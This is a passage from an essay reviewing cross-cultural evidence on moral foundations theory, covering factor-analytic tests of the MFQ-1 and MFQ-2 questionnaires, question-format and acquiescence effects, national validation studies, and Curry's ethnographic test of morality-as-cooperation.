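- The designers had used larger samples, in some cases of more than 1,000 people.

The third of these is a weak excuse. Jonathan Haidt wrote on the website for his book *The Righteous Mind* that 20 items is the shortest version he and his colleagues would endorse, so the test stayed within the limits set by the questionnaire's designers.

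Careless answering is not a very good explanation either, because two other questionnaires in the same survey gave better results. The model for the Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works, produced impossible estimates in only two countries. A six-factor personality questionnaire fitted about as well in translation as personality measures typically do in their country of origin. The Oregon researchers suggested that the Social Axioms Survey worked better across countries because an international team developed it from the start, whereas Western psychologists wrote MFQ-1 and then exported it. However, the comparison does not rule out a problem with item order, which could do more harm to a questionnaire with two formats.

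### Thirty societies pooled into two groups

By contrast, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for the model. They divided answers from 30 societies into a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD group, and the five-factor model fitted both groups, and did so better than a two-factor model. Items belonged to the same foundations in both groups, but the strength of their loadings differed.

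The data came from Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments. CFI was .94 in both the WEIRD group (4,971 respondents) and the non-WEIRD group (1,997 respondents).

Pooling countries can hide a five-factor model's failure in one of them. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, items in country A correlate at .36 within each foundation but loyalty items correlate at .42 with authority items, which implies an impossible factor correlation of 1.17. In country B, which is the same size, items also correlate at .36 within each foundation, but loyalty items correlate at only .18 with authority items, which implies a factor correlation of .50. If the two countries have the same averages and spreads, pooling them averages .42 and .18 to .30, and the implied factor correlation becomes .83. That value is possible, even though the model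 cannot separate loyalty from authority in country A.

Differences between national averages can add to this effect. Suppose two purity items are uncorrelated within each of two countries, but people in one country rate both items a full standard deviation higher. In the pooled data, the two items correlate at .20. If countries differ in their average concern for each foundation, pooling can therefore strengthen the correlations that a five-factor model needs, even though these national differences have nothing to do with how individuals within a country differ. The Oregon researchers standardised the answers within each country to remove this effect.

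Large groups also make impossible estimates less likely to arise by chance. The 27 countries had only about 300 respondents each, so chance may explain some of the Oregon failures, but it is unlikely to explain all nine in the first set.

A test with only two groups also can't detect differences within them. Two non-WEIRD societies could have quite different structures, and the test would compare only their blend with the WEIRD blend. Even so, it found unequal loadings. The results suggest that the average pattern of answers in each group separates five concerns, but pooled data can't show whether the answers in each society do.

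The two studies also used different survey questions. Doğruyol and colleagues had only the relevance half of MFQ-1, so their respondents answered questions in a single format.

### What the two question formats do to the answers

Someone may rate nearly every consideration as highly relevant to right and wrong, yet hesitate to agree with strongly worded moral statements. Their relevance answers will then be high across all the foundations, for reasons that have nothing to do with care or purity. A factor model can represent this with an additional factor *m* for each format:

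*y* = *ν* + *λη* + *μm* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the item's loading on the format factor, and the other terms are as before. Suppose every item has a standardised loading of .5 on its foundation and .4 on its format, the format factors are unrelated to each other and to the foundations, and two foundations correlate at .5.

| Pair of items | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same foundation, same format | .5 × .5 + .4 × .4 | .41 |
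| Same foundation, different formats | .5 × .5 | .25 |
| Different foundations, same format | .5 × .5 × .5 + .4 × .4 | .285 |
| Different foundations, different formats | .5 × .5 × .5 | .125 |

Items about different foundations in the same format correlate more strongly than items about the same foundation in different formats. Grouping the items by their correlations therefore partly groups them by format, as happened in the 27-country data.

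Leaving format out of the model also inflates the correlation between foundations. The 20-item form has two items per foundation in each format, and with it the estimate in this example would be about .68 when the true correlation is .5. If the true correlation were .9, the estimate would be just over 1, which is impossible. With loadings like these, format effects produce an impossible estimate only when two foundations are already close to inseparable. The Oregon researchers tried to add format factors, but two items per foundation in each format were too few for the model to have a unique solution.

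Studies that used one format and studies that used both give very different CFIs. Zakharin and Bates (2024), in *Correction*, list earlier results, including these for five-factor models:

| Respondents | Number | Question format | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American visitors to yourmorals.org | 26,014 | Both | .048 | .824 |
| New Zealand national sample | 3,994 | Both | .063 | .829 |
| Finnish national sample | 874 | Both | .078 | .749 |
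| Swedish students | 540 | Both | .072 | .679 |
| South Korean students | 478 | Both | .068 | .681 |
| Many Labs 2, Western countries | 4,971 | Relevance only | .050 | .940 |
| Many Labs 2, non-Western countries | 1,997 | Relevance only | .060 | .940 |
| Two Chinese samples | 761 | Relevance only | .080 | .930 |

The RMSEA for the Western countries in Many Labs 2 is no better than the one for American visitors to yourmorals.org, so most of the rise in CFI must come from the null model (the one with no correlations), which fits worse when items correlate more strongly. Relevance items do correlate more strongly with one another. Some of that may come from real moral concerns, and some from a habit of giving similar answers to similar-looking questions. Researchers cannot separate the two with a single format, so the rise in CFI does not show that the relevance questions measure the five foundations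 well and the judgment questions spoil the result.

It is better to keep both formats and model their effects. When Zakharin and Bates added format factors to the five-factor model, CFI rose from .72 to .84 in their British sample and from .61 to .79 among the Chinese students. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) let each item load on both its foundation and its format, using five samples with 464,229 respondents in total. Their model fitted much better than the standard one. It also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes and moral decisions, so earlier estimates of those correlations that ignored format may be inaccurate.

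Wormley and colleagues advise researchers to use this model rather than follow proposals to drop the relevance items. They leave open whether the format factors measure anything of interest and, if so, what. Their very large samples make the format problem hard to dismiss, although the researchers were not testing whether one structure holds in many countries.

### Splitting the foundations

Modelling the formats improved the fit but did not make it good, so Zakharin and Bates changed the foundations. They collected usable responses from 2,039 people in Britain, many of them students, and built a model step by step on half of the sample. They then fitted each version to the other half.

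| Model | CFI in the first half | CFI in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Five foundations and two format factors | .843 | .828 |
| Plus binding and individualizing factors | .901 | .883 |
| Plus two more foundations | .918 | .901 |
| Plus a left–right "tilt" factor | .950 | .936 |
| Plus a general factor | .963 | .956 |

The five foundations became seven. Care and fairness did not change. Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. The original purity foundation split into purity, which concerns disgusting or unnatural acts, and sanctity, which concerns chastity and God's approval. Authority lost some of its items and became a narrower concern with hierarchy.

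The tilt factor captures political leanings that run across the foundations. People high on it tended to agree that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, and to disagree that children need to learn respect for authority. The general factor raises the answers to all 30 items together. It could reflect real differences in how much people care about morality, or a tendency to agree with questionnaire items in general. MFQ-1 has no reverse-scored items, so its data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

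The final model fitted three further samples of mostly Western or American respondents, with CFIs between .96 and .97. Among 452 Chinese students, its CFI was .93, below the usual minimum, although its RMSEA of .053 was acceptable. Zakharin and Bates suggested that cultural differences or translation might explain the weaker fit.

The final model describes the answers better, but its replications are weaker evidence for seven foundations than they appear. The ordinary five-factor model uses 40 loadings and factor correlations to reproduce 435 correlations between items, while the final model uses 172. The software estimated these separately in each sample, and the estimates differed. A model this flexible can fit several samples well even if the items' loadings differ between them.

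The split in loyalty has also held up poorly. In a representative survey of 2,282 Swedish adults, the estimated correlation between loyalty to clan and loyalty to country exceeded 1 in some of the groups compared, and the analysis continued only after the two were merged back into one factor. The separation of sanctity from purity held up better. Religious Swedes scored much higher on sanctity, while religion was less related to purity. This makes sense in a secular country, where people may find an act disgusting without thinking that God objects to it. The models fitted worst among people with the least education and the lowest incomes, which suggests that even within one Western country they describe the well educated best.

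### Two factors, three factors and an extra foundation

Craig Harper and Darren Rhodes tested MFQ-1 on 750 people in two British samples and found that the five-factor model did not meet the accepted standards of fit. When they added nine items about liberty, which moral foundations theorists had proposed as a possible sixth foundation, three factors fitted best: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The first two are close to the binding and individualizing groups.

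The evidence from Iran is mixed. *Psychometric Properties of the Persian Version of Moral Foundations Questionnaire* uses three Iranian samples. When researchers let the data suggest the number of factors, they found three in one sample and two in each of the others. When they imposed five correlated factors in a confirmatory analysis, the fit was acceptable. An acceptable fit for five factors is therefore weak evidence that people's answers need five, and a study that reports only the confirmatory analysis can make the five-factor model look better supported than it is.

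Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020), in *Foundations of morality in Iran*, gave Iranians MFQ-1 and also did qualitative research to look for moral concerns that the questionnaire had missed. The qualitative research pointed to an additional foundation that they called *qeirat*, a duty to guard and protect female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. They also found that Iranians and Americans responded to the questionnaire differently enough that their raw scores can't be compared.

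*Qeirat* is hard to place in the five-part list because it combines elements of several foundations. Protecting relatives resembles care and loyalty, and guarding women's honour resembles purity, but someone who believes in *qeirat* may feel all this as one obligation. No MFQ-1 item covers it. *Qeirat* is consistent with the general theory, which predicts that cultures will build different virtues on shared foundations and allows for new foundations. But it shows how a questionnaire written elsewhere can miss a concern that local people consider important.

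Problems also appeared inside the United States. Davis, Rice and colleagues (2016) gave MFQ-1 to two samples in which most people were Black and the rest were white. Testing each foundation separately, they found equal loadings but unequal intercepts for Black and white respondents. Unequal intercepts undermine comparisons of average scores more than they undermine the structure, but separate tests cannot show whether there are five distinct foundations. The five-factor model as a whole also fitted their data poorly. Conservatism was more weakly linked to authority and purity among Black respondents than among white ones, so the usual finding that conservatives score higher on the binding foundations may depend on which Americans a study samples.

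### A faulty questionnaire or a wrong theory

Researchers who have used MFQ-1 outside its original samples often blame these failures on the questionnaire rather than on the list of five foundations. After testing it in Turkey in 2016, Yilmaz and colleagues wrote that it was not the ideal tool for measuring the theory, at least in non-English-speaking countries. Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023), introducing their study of the questionnaire in Pakistan, considered the theory's rationale largely sound but the evidence for MFQ-1 "somewhat less secure".

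There is a good case that the questionnaire itself is flawed, since the five-factor model produced impossible estimates in the United States, Germany and England as well as in Kenya and Bangladesh. The questionnaire's format clearly distorts the answers, and modelling that distortion improves the results considerably.

The most telling evidence is the scales' low reliability. Atari and colleagues, whose team includes several of the theory's founders, acknowledge that items for the same foundation often correlate too weakly to meet the conventional standard, especially in diverse or representative samples. In most less-WEIRD populations, the care and fairness scales are particularly unreliable, even though these are the foundations that almost nobody disputes. If the care items barely correlate in some country, poor items are a far more likely explanation than a lack of settled concern about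 suffering among people there.

A poor questionnaire does not fully explain these results, though. Random noise in the items should weaken correlations both within and between foundations, and confirmatory factor analysis allows for that kind of error. Noise therefore doesn't explain why loyalty, authority and purity in particular clustered together in the British three-factor result, or why the judgment items about them clustered on one factor in the 27-country data. Format effects can inflate the correlations between foundations, but the worked example shows that they push an estimate past 1 only when the correlation is already high. The simplest explanation is that people who score high on one binding foundation usually score high on the others, and that MFQ-1 then makes the weak distinction between these foundations seem absent.

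Some doubts about the list do not depend on the wording or format of MFQ-1. In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, Kollareth and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge various violations directly. Participants typically judged purity violations that posed no threat to health to be only slightly immoral, if immoral at all. They rated violations of other people's autonomy as more disgusting, and as more tainting to the soul, than purity violations. That is a problem for a theory in which disgust and spiritual contamination are supposed to distinguish purity violations from others, though it concerns only one foundation.

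The problems with MFQ-1 do little to weaken the theory's general claims, but they do undermine the specific claim that people everywhere have five separable concerns, and the inheritance explanation depends on a claim of that kind. If the questionnaire is faulty, such a structure could still exist, but the evidence for it would still be missing.

The poor fit is probably due more to the questionnaire than to the theory, but the overlap among the binding foundations looks real. Questions that share one format and were developed with people in many countries would help settle this. If the foundations separate cleanly on such questions, the old questionnaire was mostly the problem. If loyalty, authority and purity still overlap, even in only some countries, the list of foundations needs revising. Atari and colleagues designed their replacement, MFQ-2, with much of this in mind, and changed both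 the items and the list.

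## The revision into six foundations

The replacement questionnaire, MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations. Atari and colleagues kept care, loyalty, authority and purity, and divided fairness into equality and proportionality. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. MFQ-2 drops the relevance questions, so mixed question formats can no longer distort the correlations between items. Any remaining overlap between loyalty, authority and purity was harder to fix by redesign.

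### Why fairness became two foundations

Fairness can mean that everyone gets the same, or that people get what they have earned. Critics argued that moral foundations theory left out concern about inequality, including people's willingness to reduce it even when this disadvantages their own group. Others wanted the theory to treat merit separately. In 2019 Meindl and colleagues found that people's views on justice and redistribution formed two separable beliefs, one about equality and one about proportionality.

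Atari and colleagues define equality as intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as intuitions about rewards that match merit or contribution. One item from each scale shows the contrast:

- Equality: "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income."
- Proportionality: "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money."

"Morality Beyond the WEIRD" does not treat equality and proportionality as two ends of one scale. Someone can want hard work to be rewarded and also want society to be more equal, as some economically conservative and socially liberal Americans do.

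In the first pilot study by Atari and colleagues, described in the supplement, Americans' scores on the MFQ-1 fairness scale partly reflected egalitarianism but not attachment to merit. Their scores correlated at .34 with the statement that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and at .00 with the statement about hardworking people. In India the two correlations were .14 and .12.

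Another reason for the split is political. In the main study, people who cared more about equality tended to be on the left and people who cared more about proportionality tended to be on the right, so a single fairness score averages two concerns with opposite political associations.

However, the equality scale is narrower than its name suggests, since all six items are about equal shares of money, resources or rewards. The first pool of items also included "I believe everyone should have equal opportunities in life", but Atari and colleagues dropped it after the second pilot. A person who believes strongly in equal rights but not in equal incomes will therefore get a low equality score.

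### From 116 items to 36

The team wrote 116 statements and cut them down in four rounds.

| Date | Countries | Respondents | Items tested | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | United States, India | 840 | 116 | 90 |
| September 2020 | United States, India, Iran | 971 | 90 | 71 |
| January 2021 | United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | 71 | 49, plus one new item |
| May 2021 | 19 further countries | 3,902 | 50 | 36 |

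Atari and colleagues chose Iran because MFQ-1 had worked particularly badly there. They had planned for 200 Iranian respondents but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented them from paying respondents. They chose Ecuador and China because those countries and the United States were as far apart on an index of cultural distance as was practical.

In each round, the researchers removed statements that nearly everyone accepted or rejected, that repeated others, or that fit poorly with the rest of their foundation. People in India, Iran, Ecuador and China therefore had some influence on which statements were kept. This was an improvement on MFQ-1, whose designers relied heavily on English-speaking visitors to a website.

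The pilots provided much weaker evidence of how many foundations there are. The factor analyses examined one foundation at a time and fixed the number of factors at one. This can test whether the care items belong together, but not whether there are six foundations. In the second round, Atari and colleagues also analysed all the items at once. They used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real answers with those in random data of the same size. This suggested five, six or seven factors, depending on the settings. They specified six, a reasonable choice based on the theory rather than the data.

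The 19 countries in the final round were Argentina, Belgium, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, France, Ireland, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). None had taken part in the pilots. A commercial survey company recruited about 205 people in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and political orientation.

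These samples are much better than website volunteers, but the respondents were educated enough to fill in an online survey, and nobody came from a small-scale traditional society, as Atari and colleagues acknowledge. The surveys in the 19 countries used only six languages: Spanish in six countries, English in five, Arabic and French in three each, and Japanese and Russian in one each. If the Spanish wording of an item is slightly off, it could affect the results in all six countries that used it.

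### How well six factors fit

Atari and colleagues pooled the answers from all 19 countries and ran exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM). The comparative fit index (CFI) was .958 with 50 items and rose to .979 after they removed 14 items that loaded on more than one factor. The stricter multigroup confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) had a CFI of .896.

They describe the model with a CFI of .896 as fitting well and as strong evidence for configural invariance. The RMSEA of .052 and SRMR of .070 are within the usual limits, but the CFI is well below .95. Much of the gap between the two CFIs comes from the flexibility of ESEM, which has 201 free parameters for reproducing the 630 correlations between items, compared with 51 for the CFA.

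A low CFI is harder to excuse for MFQ-2 than for MFQ-1 because the new items correlate more strongly with each other. An RMSEA of .06, the usual limit, corresponds to a CFI of only about .73 for the old items among Americans, but about .86 for the new ones. MFQ-2's RMSEA is no lower than the .048 for MFQ-1 among American website visitors, so much of the rise in CFI, from .824 to .896, comes from these stronger correlations rather than from a closer match to the predicted pattern. However, fitting 19 countries at once is a much harder test than fitting one.

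The next table gives the results for each foundation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a scale's scores that comes from what its items have in common, and .70 is the usual minimum. The last two columns come from multigroup alignment.

| Foundation | Average reliability | Items loading below .30 | Unequal loadings | Unequal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .90 | 0 | 0% | 5.3% |
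| Equality | .89 | 0 | 0% | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | .83 | 2 | 0% | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | .89 | 2 | 0% | 24.6% |
| Authority | .86 | 0 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Purity | .82 | 3 | 2.6% | 39.5% |

MFQ-2 improves most clearly on its predecessor in reliability. The lowest reliability for any scale in any country is .73, for purity in Japan. However, some of the gain comes from items that repeat each other. One care item calls compassion for the suffering a crucial virtue, and another calls caring for people who have suffered an important one. People who agree with the first will almost certainly agree with the second, whatever the structure of morality.

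The purity and loyalty factors each depend mostly on a few closely related items. For purity, the items about chastity (.84) and virginity until marriage (.79) load strongly, while those about treating the body as a temple, natural medicines and foul language load at only .21, .25 and .29. Atari and colleagues still consider purity a unified construct, but these loadings look more like a factor for sexual restraint with some loosely attached items. For loyalty, the three items about loyalty to one's country load between .70 and .83, while an item about loyalty within a sports team loads at .10.

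Alignment found almost no unequal loadings, which supports a claim about structure. But about 205 people per country is a small sample for detecting unequal loadings, so the "0%" may partly reflect low statistical power.

Atari and colleagues apply the 25% rule to the intercepts and conclude that countries can be compared on every foundation except purity. Loyalty only just qualifies, because 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries) differed, and a 29th would have put it over the limit.

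Losing Purity is unfortunate because it separates WEIRD countries from others more than any other foundation does. Atari and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but by their own figures those two countries account for only 10 of the roughly 48 unequal loadings and intercepts.

Alignment also can't detect a bias that affects all items equally. Egyptians had the highest average on five of the six foundations, and Japanese respondents had the lowest on five of the six. Egyptians may care more about nearly everything moral, or they may choose high answers more readily than Japanese people do, whatever the question. Such a habit would appear in the aligned scores as a real difference in values. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires usually deal with this by centring each person's ratings on that person's own average.

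### Whether the new foundations are distinct

Atari and colleagues found that people's scores on equality and proportionality were only weakly related, with an average correlation of .21 across the 19 countries. The correlation ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the UAE. Correcting for measurement error raises the UAE figure only to about .52, so the two scales measure different things even there.

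The positive sign is stranger. One scale favours equal incomes and the other favours higher incomes for people who work harder, so a negative correlation would be natural. A habit of agreeing with statements in general could explain it. Suppose that this habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in both scores and that real concerns account for the rest. If the real concerns correlate at *ρ*, the scores correlate at

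.8*ρ* + .2

The average correlation of .21 would then mean that the real concerns are unrelated (*ρ* = .01). Belgium's −.04 would become −.30, and the UAE's .47 would become .34. If the habit is stronger in some countries than in others, the correlation will vary even between countries whose values have the same structure.

MFQ-2 can't separate moral concern from a general tendency to agree with statements, because agreement raises the score on all 36 items. The original pool had about eight reversed items, where agreement meant less concern, but none were kept. One of them was that it was not the respondent's problem if someone else had suffered. Agreement with it correlated at −.35 with MFQ-1 care in the United States, as expected, but at −.05 in India. The supplement by Atari and colleagues doesn't explain the difference, but it is what one would expect if many people in the Indian sample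 tended to agree with statements in either direction.

A later study also suggests that some respondents were agreeing with most of what they read. In it, 1,410 people, mostly Americans, completed both questionnaires and several other scales. Equality correlated at .42 with a preference for distributing rewards by merit, nearly as high as the .50 for proportionality, and it is hard to see why else egalitarians would favor merit so strongly.

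Atari and colleagues also report that the two concerns are more independent in WEIRD countries. Their estimate of this relationship is .40 with a standard error of .32, so the true value could easily be zero.

The results for the binding foundations were less encouraging in the same later study. The table shows how three of the new scales correlated with the old ones.

| MFQ-2 scale | MFQ-1 loyalty | MFQ-1 authority | MFQ-1 purity |
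|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | .70 | .67 | .59 |
| Authority | .64 | .70 | .63 |
| Purity | .64 | .65 | .76 |

Each new scale correlates most strongly with its predecessor, but the margins are small. New loyalty correlates almost as strongly with old authority as with old loyalty. New care, by contrast, correlates at .57 with old care and at −.01 with old authority. The overlap among loyalty, authority and purity remained, at least among Americans, despite better items and a single format, which suggests that it comes from people's moral views rather than from a defect of MFQ-1.

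The old fairness scale correlated at .45 with the new care scale, .33 with new equality and .20 with new proportionality. Calling the change a split of fairness is therefore a little misleading, because the two new scales together measure content that the old fairness scale barely covered, and much of what the old scale measured now falls under care.

### Individualizing and binding across 19 countries

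Atari and colleagues tested the two-way grouping of the foundations with exploratory graph analysis, which treats the foundations as points in a network. The analysis estimates the link between each pair as the correlation that remains after accounting for the other four foundations, and it sets the weakest links to zero. An algorithm then takes short random walks along the remaining links and groups the points among which the walks tend to stay.

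They started with the United States. Among 262,629 visitors to yourmorals.org who had completed MFQ-1, care and fairness formed a group nearly separate from loyalty, authority and purity. The new items gave a similar result among the 515 Americans from the third pilot, with care and equality in one group and the other four foundations, including proportionality, in the other.

In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six foundations formed a single group. Atari and colleagues write that the remaining "four" samples had two groups, but they name only three (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), which brings the total to 19. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality separated from the rest, as in the United States. In Peru, the pair was equality and purity, which no version of the theory predicts. The expected split therefore appeared in only two of the 19 countries, and even there the two groups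 were moderately related.

Atari and colleagues conclude that the complete separation of the two groups is a WEIRD phenomenon. Their results don't quite support this, because France, Belgium and Switzerland each had one group. The split has appeared in three rich English-speaking countries, which are too few to show why it occurs there.

The 16 single groups call for caution because networks estimated from about 205 people are unstable, and Peru's odd pairing may well be due to chance. A habit of agreeing with survey items would also link all the foundations and so help merge them into one group. The American result shows that MFQ-2 can produce two groups, but it came from a larger sample in a country where the habit may be weaker.

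Given these doubts, the foundations may or may not form a single group in most countries. The doubts don't support a universal two-way split, which nobody has found outside a handful of countries. If a language model's answers did separate individualizing from binding foundations, that would suggest the pattern came from the United States and similar countries rather than from humanity in general.

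Atari and colleagues also measured how central each foundation was by adding up the strengths of its links. For example, if authority has links of .4 to loyalty, .2 to purity and .1 to care, its centrality is .7. Authority was the most central foundation in 14 countries. Loyalty was most central in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco.

This looks more like a shared feature of human morality than any other network result, but the wording of the items may explain part of it. Four statements from other scales load most strongly on authority: those about recognising merit, loyalty in sports teams, pride in a community member's victory, and the body as a temple. They still count towards proportionality, loyalty and purity scores, which makes each of those scores correlate more with authority. Authority's own items are also broad, such as the one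 about everyone needing to learn from their elders, and a scale made of statements that most people find agreeable will tend to correlate with the other scales.

### Tests by other researchers

Zakharin and Bates, who had earlier proposed seven foundations for MFQ-1, tested MFQ-2 on people in Britain and the United States in 2023. They confirmed the six foundations, except that loyalty again worked better as two factors, one for country and one for clan. This agrees with the loadings Atari and colleagues reported, in which items about one's country stood apart from items about teams and communities. Zakharin and Bates's model also fit well only with individualizing and binding factors, though they noted that these might be specific to WEIRD cultures.

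The most informative tests from outside the West come from Türkiye and Ghana. Each had about 1,000 respondents, five times as many as any country in the main study, which is also enough to check the network results with different methods.

The Turkish researchers, publishing in 2024, recruited 1,892 people and analysed 1,099 after excluding incomplete responses and statistical outliers. A six-factor ESEM had a CFI of .990. The stricter CFA fit noticeably worse, with an RMSEA of about .073, above the usual limit. Five items, three of them from the authority scale, loaded more strongly on another factor than on their own.

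When the Turkish researchers added individualizing and binding factors above the six foundations, the correlations between the two ranged from .87 to an impossible 1.30. They settled on one general factor instead. A single dimension accounted for 73% of the variation in the six scores, which means that the scores correlated with one another at roughly two thirds on average. When they sorted the respondents into types, they found only two, people who scored high on everything and people who scored low on everything. (A rival questionnaire based on cooperation predicted generosity better than MFQ-2 did.)

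*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) analyses the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, who took the questionnaire in English. The six-factor CFA fit very well, with a CFI of .980 and an RMSEA of .043. CFI tends to be higher when researchers treat the answer options as ordered categories, as the Ghanaian and Turkish analyses did, so the .980 is not directly comparable with the .896 from the 19 countries.

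The model fit well, but most of the foundations were hard to tell apart. The individualizing and binding factors correlated at .97, and every foundation loaded above .90 on one of them except equality, which loaded at .41. These figures imply a correlation of at least .9 × .97 × .9, or about .79, between any two of the other five foundations. Purity had a reliability of only .58, and the individualizing score, which combined care and equality, had a reliability of .40. The study concludes that the six foundations are robust and that the two-way grouping has weak support. A less generous reading is that these students' answers separate equality from the other five foundations but do not clearly separate those five from one another.

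The Turkish and Ghanaian results make the single groups in the 19 countries more believable, since they come from larger samples and a different kind of analysis. But respondents' habit of agreeing with survey items could still explain the pattern in all three studies.

Validations in Europe have mostly been favourable:

- In Italy, Frisari, Bonora and colleagues (2025), in *Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2*, confirmed the six factors in a CFA with 947 adults and found acceptable reliability for each. They also found configural invariance between men and women.
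- In Poland, Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, found acceptable fit for six factors in three studies with 765 people.
- In Spain, Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández (2026), in *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, tested the six factors on 956 people, the first of four preregistered studies, and judged the questionnaire reliable and valid.
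- In Germany, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, examined the questionnaire and its links to political ideology, religiosity and personality.

The Polish study also provides evidence beyond fit indices. Cantarero and colleagues found that respondents who cared more about proportionality were more willing to accept sacrificing some people to save others in moral dilemmas. Proportionality was also the only foundation linked to the belief that doctors have more potential than workers to save lives. Equality, by contrast, was associated with support for the welfare state. If the two scales measured a single concern with fairness, they should not predict such different judgments.

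None of the results from these countries shows the six factors failing outright, as the 27-country study found for MFQ-1. The published results may look somewhat better than the full picture, since researchers usually translate a questionnaire because they want to use it, and a translation that failed might never be published.

### Whether six factors were bound to be confirmed

A serious objection to the six-factor evidence is that Atari and colleagues decided on six foundations before collecting any data, wrote items for those six and kept the items that behaved as the theory required. A questionnaire built this way will tend to have six factors. Someone who wrote several nearly identical statements about each of punctuality, table manners and kindness to animals would probably find three factors in most countries. That would show that people answer questions about punctuality consistently,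 but not that punctuality is a foundation of morality.

The objection is strongest against the 19-country study. The final 14 cuts were based on answers from those countries, and the CFI of .979 was calculated from the same answers. Removing the items that fit worst and then measuring the fit on the same people nearly always makes a model look better than it is. The multigroup CFA has this problem too, so .896 is probably a little too high.

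Factor analysis can only find concerns that the items cover, so the count of six partly reflects which concerns had items available. Atari and colleagues list liberty, honour, honesty and ownership among the candidates they could not include, because no measure of them works across cultures. MFQ-2 also has no scale for *qeirat*, although Atari's earlier research in Iran had pointed to it.

In defence of MFQ-2, choosing foundations in advance and selecting items to fit them does not guarantee that the model will fit in other countries. MFQ-1 was built the same way, and its model fitted poorly in country after country. MFQ-2 has now had a proper test with people in Türkiye, Italy, Ghana and Poland who had no part in choosing its items. Six factors described their answers acceptably, though in Türkiye only when the model allowed items to load on several factors.

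The new samples confirm fairly little, however. They show that the items for each foundation go together in many places, but they can't show that there are six foundations rather than eight, because respondents answered the same items. They also provide little support for separating loyalty, authority and purity, which correlated so highly in Ghana that the six-factor model's good fit is weak evidence that they are distinct. The best-supported part of the revision is the distinction between equality and proportionality, which had low correlations with each other in 19 countries and were associated with different political and moral judgments.

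A claim about shared structure depends more on the relations among the foundations than on the grouping of items, and these relations vary across countries. Equality and proportionality are unrelated in Belgium but moderately related in the UAE. Care is distinct from authority in the United States but nearly inseparable from it in Ghana. Some of this variation may come from response habits, which a version of MFQ-2 with reversed items could help to measure. Until researchers remove that influence, MFQ-2 provides much better evidence for a common list of moral concerns than for a common structure.

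## Ethnographic records and the cooperation account of morality

A questionnaire can only detect concerns that its designers wrote items for, and MFQ-2 has mostly reached people who can fill in an online survey. Ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living among a people, are less limited in both respects. Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist then at the University of Oxford, used them to test morality-as-cooperation, a rival to moral foundations theory.

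### Seven kinds of cooperation

According to the cooperation account, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, some of them evolved and some invented. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, take their list of problems from the theory of non-zero-sum games, which are interactions where both sides can gain. For example, two hunters with one carcass would each like all the meat, but both do better by splitting it than by getting injured in a fight over it.

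| Value | Problem | Behaviour that solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Relatives share genes, so neglecting them is costly | Helping kin |
| Group | People gain by acting together but must coordinate | Joining in, adopting local conventions |
| Reciprocity | A partner can take a benefit and give nothing back | Returning favours, punishing cheats |
| Bravery | Rivals would both lose by fighting over a resource | Displaying strength and courage |
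| Deference | Rivals would both lose by fighting over a resource | Giving way to the stronger party |
| Fairness | Rivals dispute something they can divide | Splitting it |
| Property | Rivals dispute something one of them already holds | Respecting possession |

Moral foundations theory has no separate foundation for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, while Curry's theory has no separate place for care or purity. Curry and his co-authors think care is too general, because looking after a child and helping a trading partner solve different problems. They think avoiding disease becomes a moral matter only when it affects other people.

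The cooperation account predicts that people in every society will consider all seven behaviours good, unless a behaviour gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

### Records from 60 societies

Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The sample was designed to represent six regions of the world. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one ethnographer lived there for over a year and knew the language. The team collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

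For each paragraph, coders decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or morally bad. Describing a behaviour as a duty or a virtue counted as approval, and so did a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights". The coders found 962 moral judgments about the seven behaviours in 761 paragraphs, and 961 of these were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, whose ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated. The coders found approval of respecting property in seven other passages about the Chuuk.

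| Behaviour | Approving passages | Societies with a record | Societies without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 | 13 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 16 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 17 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 28 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 | 25 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 51 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 6 |

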